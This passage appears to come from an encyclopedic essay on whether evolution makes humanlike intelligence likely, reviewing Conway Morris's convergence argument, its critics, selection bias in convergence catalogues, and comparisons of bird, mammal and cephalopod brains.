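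Neuron counts may not be enough to judge an animal's intelligence, either. The neurobiologist Anton Reiner argues, as Scientific American reports, that mammals and dinosaurs evolved different ways of organizing the brain and that dinosaurs could probably never have matched human cognition. Living birds, whose brains are organized like those of dinosaurs, are capable of complex cognition, but their abilities do not show whether such a brain could support humanlike intelligence. Lovejoy had earlier noted in *Evolution of Man and Its Implications for General Principles* that early hominins made tools although their brains were only about a third as large for their bodies as ours. He concluded that the human brain is not just an enlarged ape brain and that our capacity for abstract thought depends heavily on its specialized structures for speech. Russell and Séguin gave the dinosauroid a brain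 of human proportions but could not determine whether it could have learned to talk.

If Herculano-Houzel is right, complex cognition may have evolved in dinosaurs long before apes or crows existed. But that would give some reason to doubt that complex cognition leads to humanlike intelligence. *Acrocanthosaurus* lived more than 40 million years before *T. rex*, so large theropods would have had primate-like numbers of neurons for all that time without, as far as anyone knows, developing technology.

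### Would we know about an earlier civilization?

In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank considered whether geologists could detect an industrial civilization that existed many millions of years ago. They named the hypothesis after the intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*. They concluded that human industry, though only about 300 years old, will leave a clear mark in the rocks, but that this mark will in many respects resemble those of natural events, such as a sudden warming about 56 million years ago. They proposed tests that might tell an industrial cause from a natural one.

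*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) reports an estimate that all the pollution of the industrial age would fit within a centimetre of sediment. It also reports the view that we would be unlikely to find artefacts or fossils of a civilization more than 4 million years old. The review suggests looking for plastic particles in deep sediments and for the remains of large mines.

Mayr's count of one technological species therefore includes only those we could have detected, but that is not a reason to think there were others. An intelligent species also has ancestors and relatives, and in primates relative brain size grew over more than 55 million years. Fossil hunters are much more likely to find a few large-brained skulls from a period that long than the remains of three centuries of industry, and they have found no skull from the age of dinosaurs that held a brain close to human proportions.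 This argument is weaker for soft-bodied animals such as octopuses, which have no skulls and rarely fossilize.

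## Conway Morris's case from repeated evolution

Russell and Séguin defended the dinosauroid's human shape by naming a few unrelated animals that had evolved alike, such as sharks and porpoises. Conway Morris (2003), in *Life's Solution*, gave so many cases of this kind that the book has a separate five-page index for them. He used them to argue that something like a human was bound to evolve on Earth. His argument runs roughly as follows:

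1. The number of possible biological forms is vast.
2. Nearly all of them would not work.
3. Natural selection finds the few workable ones again and again, from different starting points.
4. All the main properties of humans are among the things that selection has found repeatedly.
5. Therefore, on a suitable planet and with enough time, something like a human will evolve.

In *Inevitable Humans*, a review of the book, Rolston (2005) quotes what Conway Morris calls the book's main theme, that all the principal properties of humans are convergent, so sooner or later "'we' as a biological property will emerge". Conway Morris thinks there is plenty of time for this, since Earth should stay habitable for another billion years. He also expects any suitable planet to have animals very like mammals, and some of those to be very like apes, so his conclusion covers design as well as likelihood. *Ecology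 drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* reports that he has compared evolution to a drop of water running down to the ocean, an image similar to Beatty's marble rolling to the bottom of its bowl.

### A vast space with few workable regions

Conway Morris illustrates the number of possible forms with an essay by Temple Smith and Harold Morowitz about proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and life uses about 20 kinds. A fairly small protein of 100 amino acids could therefore have any of 20^100 sequences, or about 10^130. If only one in a million of these dissolved in water, as an enzyme in a cell must, and only one in a million of those were chemically active, there would still be 10^118, far more than the number of stars in the universe. Smith and Morowitz inferred that evolution is inherently unpredictable, and on their figures two planets should almost never use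 the same proteins.

Conway Morris answers that the exact sequence hardly matters as long as the protein works. Separate lineages have evolved proteins that carry oxygen, detect light or keep the lens of an eye transparent, and these proteins did not need similar sequences. This is a good answer, but it changes what he can mean by saying that few forms work. The number of workable proteins is still enormous, though the number of general kinds, such as "oxygen carrier", may be small. If minds are like proteins in this respect, evolution could keep producing animals that solve new problems, but in a huge number of versions.

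In *First steps towards defining galactic niches*, Conway Morris argues that practically all the unoccupied regions of biological space are permanently uninhabitable, for cultures as well as for proteins. He admits that this is a research programme and not yet a conclusion. Nobody can inspect the empty regions directly, so his evidence is that lineages keep ending up in the same places. If a problem had a thousand equally accessible solutions, two lineages evolving at random would have only a one in a thousand chance of reaching the same one. When unrelated lineages repeatedly reach the same solution, there are probably few available, unless the lineages inherited something that steered them the same way.

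### From enzymes to farms

His best molecular case is carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that speeds up the reaction between carbon dioxide and water. It has evolved independently at least five times, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Life's Solution* (2024), a summary of a lecture he gave. In the lecture, he predicted that carbon-based life everywhere would have to evolve it. The different versions have unrelated sequences and shapes, but nearly all of them hold a zinc atom where the reaction happens. The prediction is plausible because the problem the enzyme solves comes from chemistry, which is the same on every planet.

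Camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a retina, evolved separately in vertebrates, in octopuses and their relatives, and in some jellyfish. The common ancestor of vertebrates and octopuses had at most a simple eyespot. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, adds the warnowiids, single-celled plankton with a tiny camera eye inside the cell, which makes at least four origins. The eyes differ in structure. For example, an octopus's light-sensitive cells face the light, while a vertebrate's face away from it. The eyes also occur in very different organisms, since a jellyfish has no obvious brain and a warnowiid has no nerve cells.

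Most animals detect smells with proteins from the same large family that animals use to detect light. These proteins cross the cell membrane seven times. Insects use this family in their eyes and could presumably have used it for smell too, but they evolved a separate family of smell receptors, which also cross the membrane seven times. Conway Morris takes this resemblance as a sign that animals have essentially one way to turn light or a chemical into a nerve signal. The two families are less alike than he suggests, because the insect smell receptors sit the other way round in the membrane and work as channels for charged atoms, whereas the older receptors set off a chain of reactions inside the cell.

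Farming is an example closer to human life. Leafcutter ants carry pieces of leaf to underground gardens, where they grow a fungus and eat it. In 2005 the biologist Ulrich Mueller and colleagues counted nine separate origins of fungus farming in insects, with one in ants, one in termites and seven in beetles. Rolston doubts that this has much to do with human agriculture, in which one generation teaches the next to select seeds, plough fields and grind grain. An ant inherits its routine, and none of these insects had to work out how to farm, so their farming is weak evidence that the intelligence behind human farming recurs.

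Conway Morris also cites the similar societies of sperm whales and elephants. Both live in lasting groups of related females and their young, while adult males mostly live apart. These animals are intelligent as well as social, so they are more relevant than ants to the evolution of intelligence. But as mammals, they are much more closely related to each other than an octopus is to a human.

Language is the property most important to his argument. The ability to learn new sounds by copying them has evolved separately in several groups of birds and mammals, including songbirds, parrots, bats and whales. In *Life's Solution* Conway Morris described dolphins and bonobos as "poised on the threshold of articulation", in a passage Rolston quotes, and called language "an evolutionary inevitability". But only humans have language, although several other lineages have some of its ingredients. Parrots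 copy speech well but don't use it as people do, and bonobos can learn to use symbols but are poor at copying sounds.

### Catalogues, forced moves and good tricks

The palaeontologist George McGhee compiled a similar catalogue in *Convergent Evolution* (2011), with tables of the lineages that evolved each trait. *On the Limits of Diversity* (Klimentidis, 2012), a review of the book, reports that plants evolved into trees in nine lineages and that algae evolved eyespots 11 times. McGhee attributes such repetition to the limited number of ways to make a living on Earth. In a chapter on minds, he includes group hunting, mourning, building and self-awareness among the repeated behaviours.

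Whether an animal is judged self-aware depends on how researchers test it, whereas anyone can check whether a plant is a tree. Conway Morris himself doubts one common test, in which an animal has to recognize itself in a mirror, because nearly all the animals that passed had grown up in close contact with people. McGhee's conclusion is also more cautious than Conway Morris's. Klimentidis reads McGhee as holding that evolution is predictable and inevitable only to some extent.

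In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between forced moves and Good Tricks in evolution. A forced move, a term from chess, is the only move that avoids disaster. A Good Trick is a design so useful that it is likely to evolve in one lineage or another. Dennett argued against Gould that a replay of evolution would produce the same tricks, though not necessarily in the same lineages. Carbonic anhydrase may be close to a forced move, but camera eyes can only be a Good Trick, since most species do without them.

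Humanlike intelligence is not a forced move, because the millions of lineages Mayr points to never evolved it. It could still be a good trick, since only one lineage on a planet needs to evolve it. The usual evidence for a good trick is that more than one lineage has evolved it independently, but only one has evolved humanlike intelligence.

### From the parts to the whole

Even if every property of humans has evolved repeatedly, the properties may not often evolve together. As with Mayr's conditions, a lot depends on whether meeting one makes the next more likely. If the properties evolve independently, very few lineages will have them all. But if skilful hands favour tool use and tool use favours larger brains, the combination could be common. We can't tell which is the case from a list that records each trait separately.

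Rolston makes a related objection. He argues that evolution has to converge "upward", and that many convergences do not. Plants, for instance, have repeatedly evolved leaves with toothed edges without becoming more complex. He also points to steps that seem to have happened only once and then changed what later organisms could do. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell. Conway Morris accepts that current evidence suggests a single origin for mitochondria, but thinks that several origins could have become indistinguishable over time. He adds that an amoeba called *Paulinella* captured a photosynthetic bacterium independently of the ancestors of plants. Such captures can therefore happen more than once, though the one that led to mitochondria may still have been unique.

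Conway Morris's second argument is what he calls inherency, the idea that the ingredients of a complex organ often exist long before the organ does. Amphioxus, a small marine animal related to the vertebrates, has little more than a swelling at the front of its nerve cord. Yet molecular evidence suggests that this swelling has regions equivalent to the three divisions of a vertebrate brain. Plants produce acetylcholine, which animals use to send signals between nerve cells, and the growing tips of bamboo can contain 80 times the concentration found in a rat's brain.

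Inherency and convergence are in tension. The more of the mind's ingredients all animals inherited, the less independently their minds evolved, and the weaker crows and octopuses are as evidence about a planet where those ingredients never appeared. Having the ingredients also does not guarantee a substantial brain, since the amphioxus lineage has had them for some 500 million years and still has almost no brain.

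In Nautilus' *If the World Began Again, Would Life as We Know It Exist?*, Conway Morris suggests that dolphins or crows might have taken our place. In *Life's Solution*, he wrote that if humans hadn't walked out of Africa, "our analogues would have strolled out of South America, holding tools". The South American monkeys that support Lineweaver's view count against this, since none of them became anything like human.

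Conway Morris also argues that the asteroid mattered less than Gould thought. He says mammals were already diversifying before the impact and would have taken over the temperate regions from reptiles anyway when the climate cooled. On this view, the mass extinction only brought the outcome forward by about 50 million years. Fossils support the early diversification of mammals, but the argument from cold is doubtful. Dinosaurs lived in Alaska in the late Cretaceous, where winters were dark and often freezing, and their descendants the penguins breed in Antarctica.

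### A lonely universe

The full title of the 2003 book is *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*. Conway Morris thought humans were inevitable only on a suitable planet, and that such planets were probably very rare. The book's chapter on the strangeness of Earth covers its size, its position, its large Moon and Jupiter's influence on comets. If a suitable planet had a 90 percent chance of producing a humanlike species, but only one galaxy in ten contained such a planet, more than nine galaxies in ten would have no humanlike species.

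Mayr held the opposite view from Conway Morris on both planets and intelligence, but he also expected a radio search to find nothing, so we can't use a failed search to decide which of them is right.

By the time Conway Morris published *The Runes of Evolution* in 2015, astronomers had found more Earth-like planets, and he accepted that they seemed far more common than scientists had thought a few years earlier. The University of Cambridge summary reports that he considered limbs, brains and intelligence "almost guaranteed" on such planets. Even if the odds were only one in 100, he said, there should be a very large number of intelligent species, and they would probably resemble us. He nevertheless said that we are alone.

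This is a version of the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where all the extraterrestrials were. By 2022 Conway Morris had sharpened it by arguing that visitors should have reached Earth by the Cambrian, because many planetary systems are billions of years older than ours and a civilization might colonize the galaxy in about 100 million years. He found none of the usual explanations for their absence convincing and suggested that the universe might not be purely material.

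Conway Morris could have given a less drastic answer, that life almost never starts. The galaxy could then be empty even if evolution is as predictable as he believes, because lineages can converge only after life has begun. He would have had to give up only his expectation that life will arise wherever it can. He had already said in 2015 that we don't necessarily understand how life originates.

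### The gap between humans and animals

In 2022 Conway Morris also published *From Extraterrestrials to Animal Minds*, in which he rejects six ideas about evolution that he regards as myths, including the idea that human and animal minds differ only in degree. The publisher's description refers to an "unbridgeable gulf" between humans and even chimpanzees. He made the same case in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, which draws on the book. This position differs strikingly from what he had written in *Life's Solution*.

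| Ability | Conway Morris in 2003 | Conway Morris in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Inevitable, with dolphins and bonobos close to it | Animal calls are very unlikely to contain even a proto-language |
| Culture | A continuum on which humans have gone further | Animals learn but never teach |
| Tools | Toolmakers from South America could have taken our place | Outside the laboratory, animals never use one tool to make another |
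| Reasoning | Evolution will in time produce intelligence | Animals do not understand that things happen for a reason |

In one experiment he cites, crows drop stones into tubes of water to bring floating food within reach. The experimenters then hide a connection between two of the tubes. He says a child soon discovers which arrangement works, while a crow learns it only by laborious trial and error.

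If Conway Morris is right about animals, then language, teaching and causal reasoning have each evolved only once. The main properties of humans would then not all be convergent, and the exceptions would be the ones that matter most to his conclusion. His argument had this difficulty from the start, since he had already written in 2003 that humans are "utterly different", but the later book makes it much harder to overlook.

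Conway Morris could reply that some species has to be first, and that others would cross the gap if they had another few hundred million years. That would explain why only humans have crossed it so far, but convergence would no longer be the evidence that other species will. He suggests asking how humans became *Homo narrans*, the storytelling species, and argues that materialist explanations miss the point. Examples of convergence such as camera eyes and farming ants do not support this suggestion, whatever its merits.

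The other way to restore consistency is to shrink the gap. Some of his denials seem too strong. Adult meerkats, for instance, give their pups dead scorpions, then disabled ones and finally live ones, and many biologists count this as teaching. The gap looks wide partly because every species between us and our last common ancestor with chimpanzees is extinct. Conway Morris puts Neanderthals on our side of the gap, and if *Homo erectus* were still alive, it might be hard to say where the gap began. In *The author doth protest too much* (2023), a blog post on the book, Matheson accuses Conway Morris of undoing his own previous chapter, where he had used convergence and the bushy shape of the evolutionary tree to dismiss "missing links".

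Conway Morris won the Templeton Prize in April 2026. In its announcement, the John Templeton Foundation (2026) credits him with showing that evolution may be far more constrained than biologists had assumed. It adds that intelligence, "even high intelligence, may be a regular outworking of the evolutionary process", however often evolution is rerun. The word "may" is appropriate, since there is only one known example. In his statement for the prize, Conway Morris said that his work on convergence had now led him to the question of human uniqueness.

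## Selection bias and teleology in lists of convergent cases

Conway Morris's index and McGhee's tables record the lineages that evolved a trait but leave out those that faced the same problem and solved it another way or never solved it. Without those cases, nobody can work out how often lineages facing a problem evolve a given trait.

### The missing denominator

Suppose that 1,000 lineages could have benefited from one trait and 20 of them evolved it, while 25 could have benefited from another trait and 20 of them evolved that. A list of convergent cases would show both traits as having evolved 20 times, even though the success rate is 2 percent for the first and 80 percent for the second.

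As with Mayr's count of species, a trait can be likely to evolve even at a low rate per lineage if there are enough lineages. But if a planet has only ten suitable lineages, the chance that at least one evolves the trait is 18 percent at a rate of 2 percent per lineage and nearly 100 percent at a rate of 80 percent. Not knowing the rate therefore matters most for traits that few lineages could evolve, and humanlike intelligence is probably one of them.

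Powell and Mariscal give one actual count of failures. About 70 lineages with eyespots, the vast majority, have never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. They don't think this count saves Gould's claim that important outcomes would not recur even in thousands of replays, because a handful of independent successes within a single history is evidence against it, however many other lineages failed. This is a good reply for eyes, but it doesn't help with humanlike intelligence, which has evolved only once.

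They also point out that it is hard to decide what counts as a failure, since someone can always say that the lineage's circumstances were different. Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, ran into this problem on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Conway Morris assumes that selection always pushes organisms towards any workable way of life, so some lineage will eventually adopt it. Coyne's counterexample is that no snake has evolved to eat grass, although snakes have been around for 125 million years and there is plenty of grass. He adds that anyone can reply that no such niche exists, but this makes the claim that all niches fill up true by definition. Some of his readers made nearly that reply, suggesting that digesting grass takes a bulky gut, which a slithering animal can't easily carry.

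Conway Morris explains the absence of wheeled animals in a similar way. Wheels need hard, flat surfaces, and much of the natural world is muddy. He may well be right about wheels, and Coyne's readers may be right about snakes. But if biologists explain away every absence after the fact, they count only the lineages that succeeded, and every trait has a success rate of 100 percent. To avoid this, they would have to decide which lineages had a real opportunity to evolve a trait before checking which ones did.

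### Coarse descriptions and human traits

The number of convergent cases also depends on how finely a biologist describes the trait. Ants and people, for example, both count as farmers only if farming is described very coarsely. Suppose that animals evolve at random and we score them on yes-or-no features. With three features there are eight possible combinations, so two unrelated animals will match on all three one time in eight. With 20 features they will match about one time in a million. *The Evolutionary History of Siphonophore Tentilla*, a study of the stinging side branches on the tentacles of some colonial relatives of jellyfish, makes the same point about measured shapes, which are more likely to converge for a given amount of evolutionary change when they have fewer dimensions.

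Powell and Mariscal use hearing as an example. Insects have evolved an ear with a vibrating drum more than 20 times, on their bodies, wings and legs, and vertebrates evolved a similar ear with very different developmental machinery. If "hearing" also covers any other organ that detects vibrations, it becomes even more likely to evolve in a replay, but we could then predict little about what the organ would be like. A broad description can therefore support a claim that a trait is likely to evolve while providing almost no evidence about its design. Conway Morris wants to draw conclusions about both, so he needs cases that still match when described in detail.

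He also chose many of his traits because humans have them. An elephant could compile a similar list of its own traits. Walruses and warthogs have tusks, tapirs have short flexible snouts, and the largest dinosaurs had enormous bodies on legs like pillars. The elephant would find that all its main properties are convergent, and might conclude that something like an elephant was bound to evolve. Coyne asks why human intelligence should be any more inevitable than the elephant's trunk. Each entry on the elephant's list would still be evidence that the trait recurs. But as with Lineweaver's imagined plot of nose lengths, the list would not show that evolution tends towards elephants, because its author chose the traits by starting from elephants. It would also leave out traits that elephants lack, such as the legless bodies that lizards have evolved repeatedly.

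Teleology, the explanation of events by a goal they serve, can enter a list of facts in this way. Rolston quotes Conway Morris as saying that life shows "a kind of homing instinct" and that in evolutionary biology we can only "retrodict and not predict". The second statement fits poorly with Conway Morris's later claim, in his 2010 paper, that evolution is remarkably predictable. Rolston imagines alien biologists watching Earth before the Cambrian. On Conway Morris's account, they could not have said where life was heading and would have recognized the inevitable outcomes only after they had happened. To test his view, someone in the aliens' position would have to list the expected traits before seeing which ones evolved.

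### The theistic reading

Conway Morris, a Christian, ends *Life's Solution* by moving toward what he calls a theology of evolution. He says that nothing in the book presupposes or proves the existence of God, but that "all is congruent". William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, objects in his Christianity Today review, *Everything That Rises Must Converge* (2004), that on Conway Morris's own account evolution is just as congruent with Richard Dawkins's atheism. He adds that convergence shows at most that evolution has to follow certain paths, not that it has goals. Dembski is right on both points. If convergence is equally likely with or without a God, observing it gives no reason to prefer either view.

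Coyne, an atheist, attributes the belief that humans were inevitable to a faith that God meant to create them. He may be right about the motive, but that wouldn't make the argument wrong. Whether camera eyes evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates doesn't depend on what Conway Morris hoped to find. Dawkins also emphasizes convergence, and in a comment on Coyne's post he says the whole point of the argument is that natural selection produces complex adaptations without design. Still, if an author would prefer humans to be inevitable, or to be an accident, that is a good reason to check how he chose his cases, since people can select evidence for a conclusion they like without noticing.

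### Gouldian repetition and true convergence

Even a list that includes every failure can mislead if it combines cases with different causes. Powell and Mariscal call this the lumping problem. Crustaceans, for example, have repeatedly turned their front walking legs into feeding appendages through the same inherited developmental pathways. Gould cited this case, and his view predicts such repetition because inherited machinery makes some changes easier than others. McGhee refutes the idea that evolution never repeats itself, but Gould didn't believe that.

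Powell and Mariscal call repeated evolution "Gouldian repetition" when it results from selection acting on radically contingent inherited machinery, and "true convergence" otherwise. The thesis of robust replicability is that life widely faces the same problems, that these problems have few solutions, and that selection can reach those solutions from very different starting points. The thesis needs true convergence as evidence because Gouldian repetition supports none of these claims. In Gouldian repetition, the inherited body plan may have created the problem, restricted the solutions and made one of them easy to reach.

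Some biases in development are compatible with true convergence. The hammerhead ribozyme, a piece of RNA that cuts itself, has evolved many times, quite possibly because of how RNA sequences correspond to structures. Such a bias could exist wherever there is RNA, so it would not depend on the history of a particular lineage.

Powell and Mariscal propose judging each case by its specificity, independence and scope, and the best evidence against Gould scores high on all three. Specificity is the number of features that the similar traits share, so blubber is more specific than insulation. Independence is how far the lineages produced the trait without relying on the same inherited mechanisms. Biologists can test this by disabling genes, or estimate it roughly from how distantly the lineages are related. Scope is how common the necessary conditions are, so the rarest condition limits it.

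| Case | Specificity | Independence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant mimicry | Fairly high | Limited, since all the mimics are arthropods | Narrow, since it requires ants |
| *Anolis* lizards | High | Low | Narrow, since it requires *Anolis* lizards |
| Streamlined bodies | Low | High | Wide |
| Image-forming eyes | High | High, with some shared genes and cell types | Wide |

Insects and spiders have evolved a resemblance to ants more than 70 times, one of the highest counts in *Life's Solution*. This is weak evidence about what would evolve on other planets, or even in a replay of evolution on Earth, because if ants were an accident, most replays would have no ants to imitate. Mimicry in general might well recur, but Gould could accept a claim that vague.

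*Anolis* lizards live on Caribbean islands, where separate populations have repeatedly evolved the same set of forms, such as short-legged lizards that live on twigs and long-legged ones that live low on tree trunks. In 1998 Losos and his colleagues presented this as evidence against Gould's view, and Beatty later read it the same way. Powell and Mariscal object that although the islands are isolated, the lizards' development is not independent, because every population began as *Anolis*. Their objection rules out using the lizards to show that very different ancestors would reach the same result. The lizards are better evidence against the other sense of contingency that Beatty distinguished, in which similar populations in similar environments evolve differently.

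Sharks, dolphins, ichthyosaurs and squid all have bodies that taper at both ends. McGhee predicts that large, fast animals in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would also have this shape and would look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. Powell and Mariscal agree about the tapered shape and think Gould would have too. They reject the prediction of a closer resemblance because a squid is streamlined but otherwise looks little like a shark. Only vertebrates, which share an inherited body plan, have evolved the more detailed resemblance to dolphins.

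### Shared genes and cells in eyes

Powell and Mariscal consider image-forming eyes among the strongest cases against Gould, though not a decisive one. Eyes that evolved separately match in detail, with a similar arrangement of cornea, lens and retina. The case applies widely because light is common in the universe and obeys the same laws everywhere. Suitable materials also seem easy to find, since different lineages have evolved transparent lenses from different proteins.

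It is difficult to establish whether similar traits evolved independently. Eyes are a Gouldian repetition only if some shared inheritance made them alike and that inheritance could easily have been different. The shared gene *Pax6* fails the first condition because it triggers the development of eyes without making them alike. It meets the second, since nothing about its function seems to require that particular gene, and its use in so many animals looks like an accident of history.

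Light-sensitive cells are the more serious problem. Two types of them probably existed in the common ancestor of insects, molluscs and vertebrates. On one account, both types descend from a single light-sensitive cell among the early cyanobacteria, which more complex cells later absorbed. An eye can't work without such cells, so the shared inheritance matters. But we don't know whether the cells were unlikely to evolve, because a trait that evolved only once may still have been likely. Powell and Mariscal conclude that complex eyes are robust provided that light-sensitive cells already exist.

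Berger, Stoilova and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive molecular convergence is pervasive across deep time*, looked for cases where natural selection had made the same changes to proteins in separate lineages of jellyfish and their relatives, a group that has evolved eyes at least nine times. Genes known to be involved in eye development had somewhat more of these changes in comparisons between species with eyes, but they often had them in species without eyes too. So finding the same change in two lineages with eyes is not enough to show that it helped produce the eyes.

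Powell and Mariscal's distinction is of limited use for intelligence because biologists can classify a repetition as Gouldian only if they know that the inherited machinery was radically contingent, which is often the point in dispute. For example, all intelligent animals share nerve cells, but nobody knows whether the evolution of nerve cells was a fluke. The tests can't settle that, although they can show whether animals that already had nerve cells evolved the rest of the machinery for intelligence independently.

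### Repetitions lost from the record

Lists of convergent cases may also miss cases that have disappeared. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, examined 23 innovations that biologists had considered unique and 55 that had evolved repeatedly. Live Science gives the genetic code, sex, feathers, turtle shells and human language as examples of supposedly unique innovations, and eyes, ears and venom injection as examples of repeated ones. Vermeij found that most of the supposedly unique innovations were much older than the repeated ones, dating back more than half a billion years. He suggested that many of them had evolved several times and that the other instances had disappeared.

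His evidence came from groups that had fairly recently evolved a repeated innovation, such as the labral tooth, a projection on the shell that some sea snails use to attack prey. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports that 50 to 75 percent of the groups with a fossil record contained five or fewer species. Groups that small can easily die out without leaving a trace. *Paulinella*, the amoeba that captured a photosynthetic bacterium independently of the ancestors of plants, has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died a billion years ago, biologists would almost certainly think that such a capture had happened only once. Two closely related lineages that evolved the same innovation may also accumulate so many genetic changes over time that biologists can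 no longer tell that it arose separately in each.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a trait evolved ten times and each origin had a 10 percent chance of leaving a detectable trace. If we knew about the trait at all, there would be about a 60 percent chance that we knew of only one origin.

The argument shows only that repetitions could have vanished. If the oldest innovations really were improbable, they would also look unique and old. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* contrasts Vermeij's conclusion with a study by Conte and colleagues, who found that lineages reuse the same genetic changes less often the longer ago they diverged. The paper suggests that the findings differ partly because Vermeij and Conte's group examined different kinds of repetition.

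Vermeij's later work with Tracy Thomson makes the pattern harder to interpret. According to UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined*, they identified 96 unique traits in molluscs, of which 46 evolved in the first 96 million years and 50 in the next 444 million. The rate fell from about one every 2 million years to one every 9 million. Vermeij takes this to mean that events at the start of a history are unique and that later ones repeat. But in 2006 he argued that the uniqueness of ancient innovations may be an illusion. Both could be true to some extent, but it is hard to know how much of the early uniqueness is real, because older repetitions are the most likely to be missing.

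Human language was the exception in Vermeij's 2006 study because it is recent, so there haven't been half a billion years for evidence of any parallels to disappear. Even so, UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* reports that he considers language one of the good ideas that would reappear if evolution were replayed. Neither part of his evidence supports this, since language has no known parallels and lost evidence is a poor explanation for their absence.

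Vermeij's other explanation for uniqueness is that the first lineage to evolve something may prevent others from doing so. Bacteria have two main systems for capturing energy from light, one based on chlorophyll and one on a simpler molecule called retinal. The first makes better use of the available light, and the second produces more energy for the protein it needs. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that together they left no room for a third system, even if one would have been easy to evolve. If so, later lineages had no fair chance to evolve phototrophy, and counting them as failures would make it look harder to evolve than it is.

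### How much convergence chance produces

Two lineages can become alike by chance, so a count of convergences means little until we know how many to expect from random evolution. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* explains that this is a particular problem in proteins, because each position has only 20 possible amino acids. If two lineages each replace the same amino acid at random, their replacements will match about one time in 19. Researchers therefore calculate how many matches chance would produce and look for proteins with more. An early version of the test gave too many false positives because it ignored that different positions favour different amino acids.

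Anatomists now use similar tests, since *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution* lists "mere chance" among the recognized causes of similarity. *Developmental tuning of mineralization drives morphological diversity of gill cover bones*, a study of sculpins and related fish, uses two measures proposed by the biologist C. Tristan Stayton. The first is how much of the greatest past difference between lineages has since closed, as a proportion. If two lineages were once at most 10 units apart in shape and are now 2 units apart, they have closed 80 percent of the gap. The second counts how many times lineages have entered the region of similar shapes from outside, much like the count in a list of convergences. The researchers then simulated random evolution on the same family tree 999 times to see how often chance alone would match the observed values.

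*There may be many ways to be an herbivorous fish* also uses simulations, but it avoids choosing its cases by their outcome. It groups fish by diet and then tests whether the plant-eaters evolved similar bodies, so a plant-eating group that kept a different shape would appear in the data as a failure to converge.

Berger and colleagues compared about 470 million pairs of evolutionary branches across 86 species and found 426,322 cases of convergence in proteins. Those cases would make an impressive list, but the rate was only 0.091 percent. That was still more than they expected from lineages adapting separately and occasionally changing the same genes by coincidence, even when the lineages had been apart for hundreds of millions of years. But species that had independently evolved eyes had no more of this molecular convergence overall than other species.

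Beating chance doesn't establish true convergence, because lineages with the same inherited bias will also become alike more often than a random simulation predicts. A Gouldian repetition can therefore pass the test easily. Comparing close and distant relatives provides a further check, since both would converge equally often if starting points didn't matter. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* argues that distant relatives converge less often, because their different starting points and the accidents of mutation send them in increasingly different directions. Berger and colleagues also found that convergence declined with distance, although distance explained only a small part of the variation. This decline supports Gould's claim that ancestry matters, but it also makes the convergences between very distant lineages more impressive.

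### What a fair dataset on intelligence would record

Dawkins has called for a systematic study of how often evolution has taken various paths. In his comment on Coyne's post, he counts several dozen origins of eyes, about a dozen of stings, four each of flight and echolocation, and one of language with recursive grammar. He infers that language was neither inevitable nor very unlikely on Earth. The second claim doesn't follow from a single case, and he doesn't say how often any of these traits failed to evolve.

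A fair dataset on intelligence would select lineages without regard to how clever they are. It might include every group of land vertebrates that lives in lasting societies and has to extract hidden food. The compilers would record which groups passed a fixed set of tests, which failed and which nobody has tested, so that untested groups aren't counted as failures. They would also count origins of intelligence instead of clever species, because a hundred clever species of parrot might have inherited their abilities from one ancestor. Some of their relatives may have since lost those abilities.

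The choice of tests would affect the result as much as the choice of animals. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model* notes that wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes can all follow another animal's gaze, and quotes a comparative study by Roth and Dicke that found no higher human ability that lacks precursors in other animals. Counting precursors as successes would make intelligence look common, so the dataset would need separate entries for each grade of intelligence. If 60 lineages had the right opportunities, six evolved complex cognition and one of those six became humanlike, the rate for the first step would be 10 percent, but the estimate for the second would rest on only one success.

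Each entry would also need a length of time, because a lineage that failed for 50 million years is stronger evidence of difficulty than one that failed for a million. Failures since humans spread around the world belong in a separate column, as humans may have prevented rivals from evolving. To judge independence, the compilers would have to describe how each animal's nervous system produces its abilities and which parts it inherited, which is especially important for birds and mammals. Those descriptions would also provide evidence on the design question, which counting successes cannot answer.

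Extinct animals would leave many gaps in the dataset, since a fossil skull shows roughly how large a brain was but not what the animal could learn. The dataset would also contain only one case of humanlike intelligence, however carefully anyone compiled it. An observation selection effect guarantees that one case, so most of the information about how hard such intelligence is to evolve would have to come from lineages that did not evolve it.

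## Brains and behaviour in birds, mammals and cephalopods

Crows, apes and octopuses are the usual examples of intelligence that evolved more than once. How strongly they support convergence depends on what they inherited from their common ancestors. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, a lizardlike animal according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). Its brain has left no trace, but it must have had a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, since all living vertebrates have one. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, a comparison of turtles and geckos, suggests that the ancestor's pallium already had several of the subdivisions seen in living reptiles.

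Vertebrates and cephalopods separated well over 500 million years ago, much earlier than birds and mammals did. Their last common ancestor was probably a small wormlike animal. It had nerve cells, but biologists disagree about whether it had a brain. Clams belong to the same phylum as octopuses and have only a few small clusters of nerve cells, so cephalopods almost certainly evolved their large brains independently of vertebrates. It is much harder to tell how far crows and apes evolved their intelligence independently.

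### Planning in jays, apes and ravens

Many corvids hide food and come back for it later, which makes them good subjects for experiments on planning. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and their colleagues let scrub-jays spend some mornings in a compartment with breakfast and others in one without. When the researchers unexpectedly gave the birds nuts one evening, the birds hid more of them in the compartment without breakfast.

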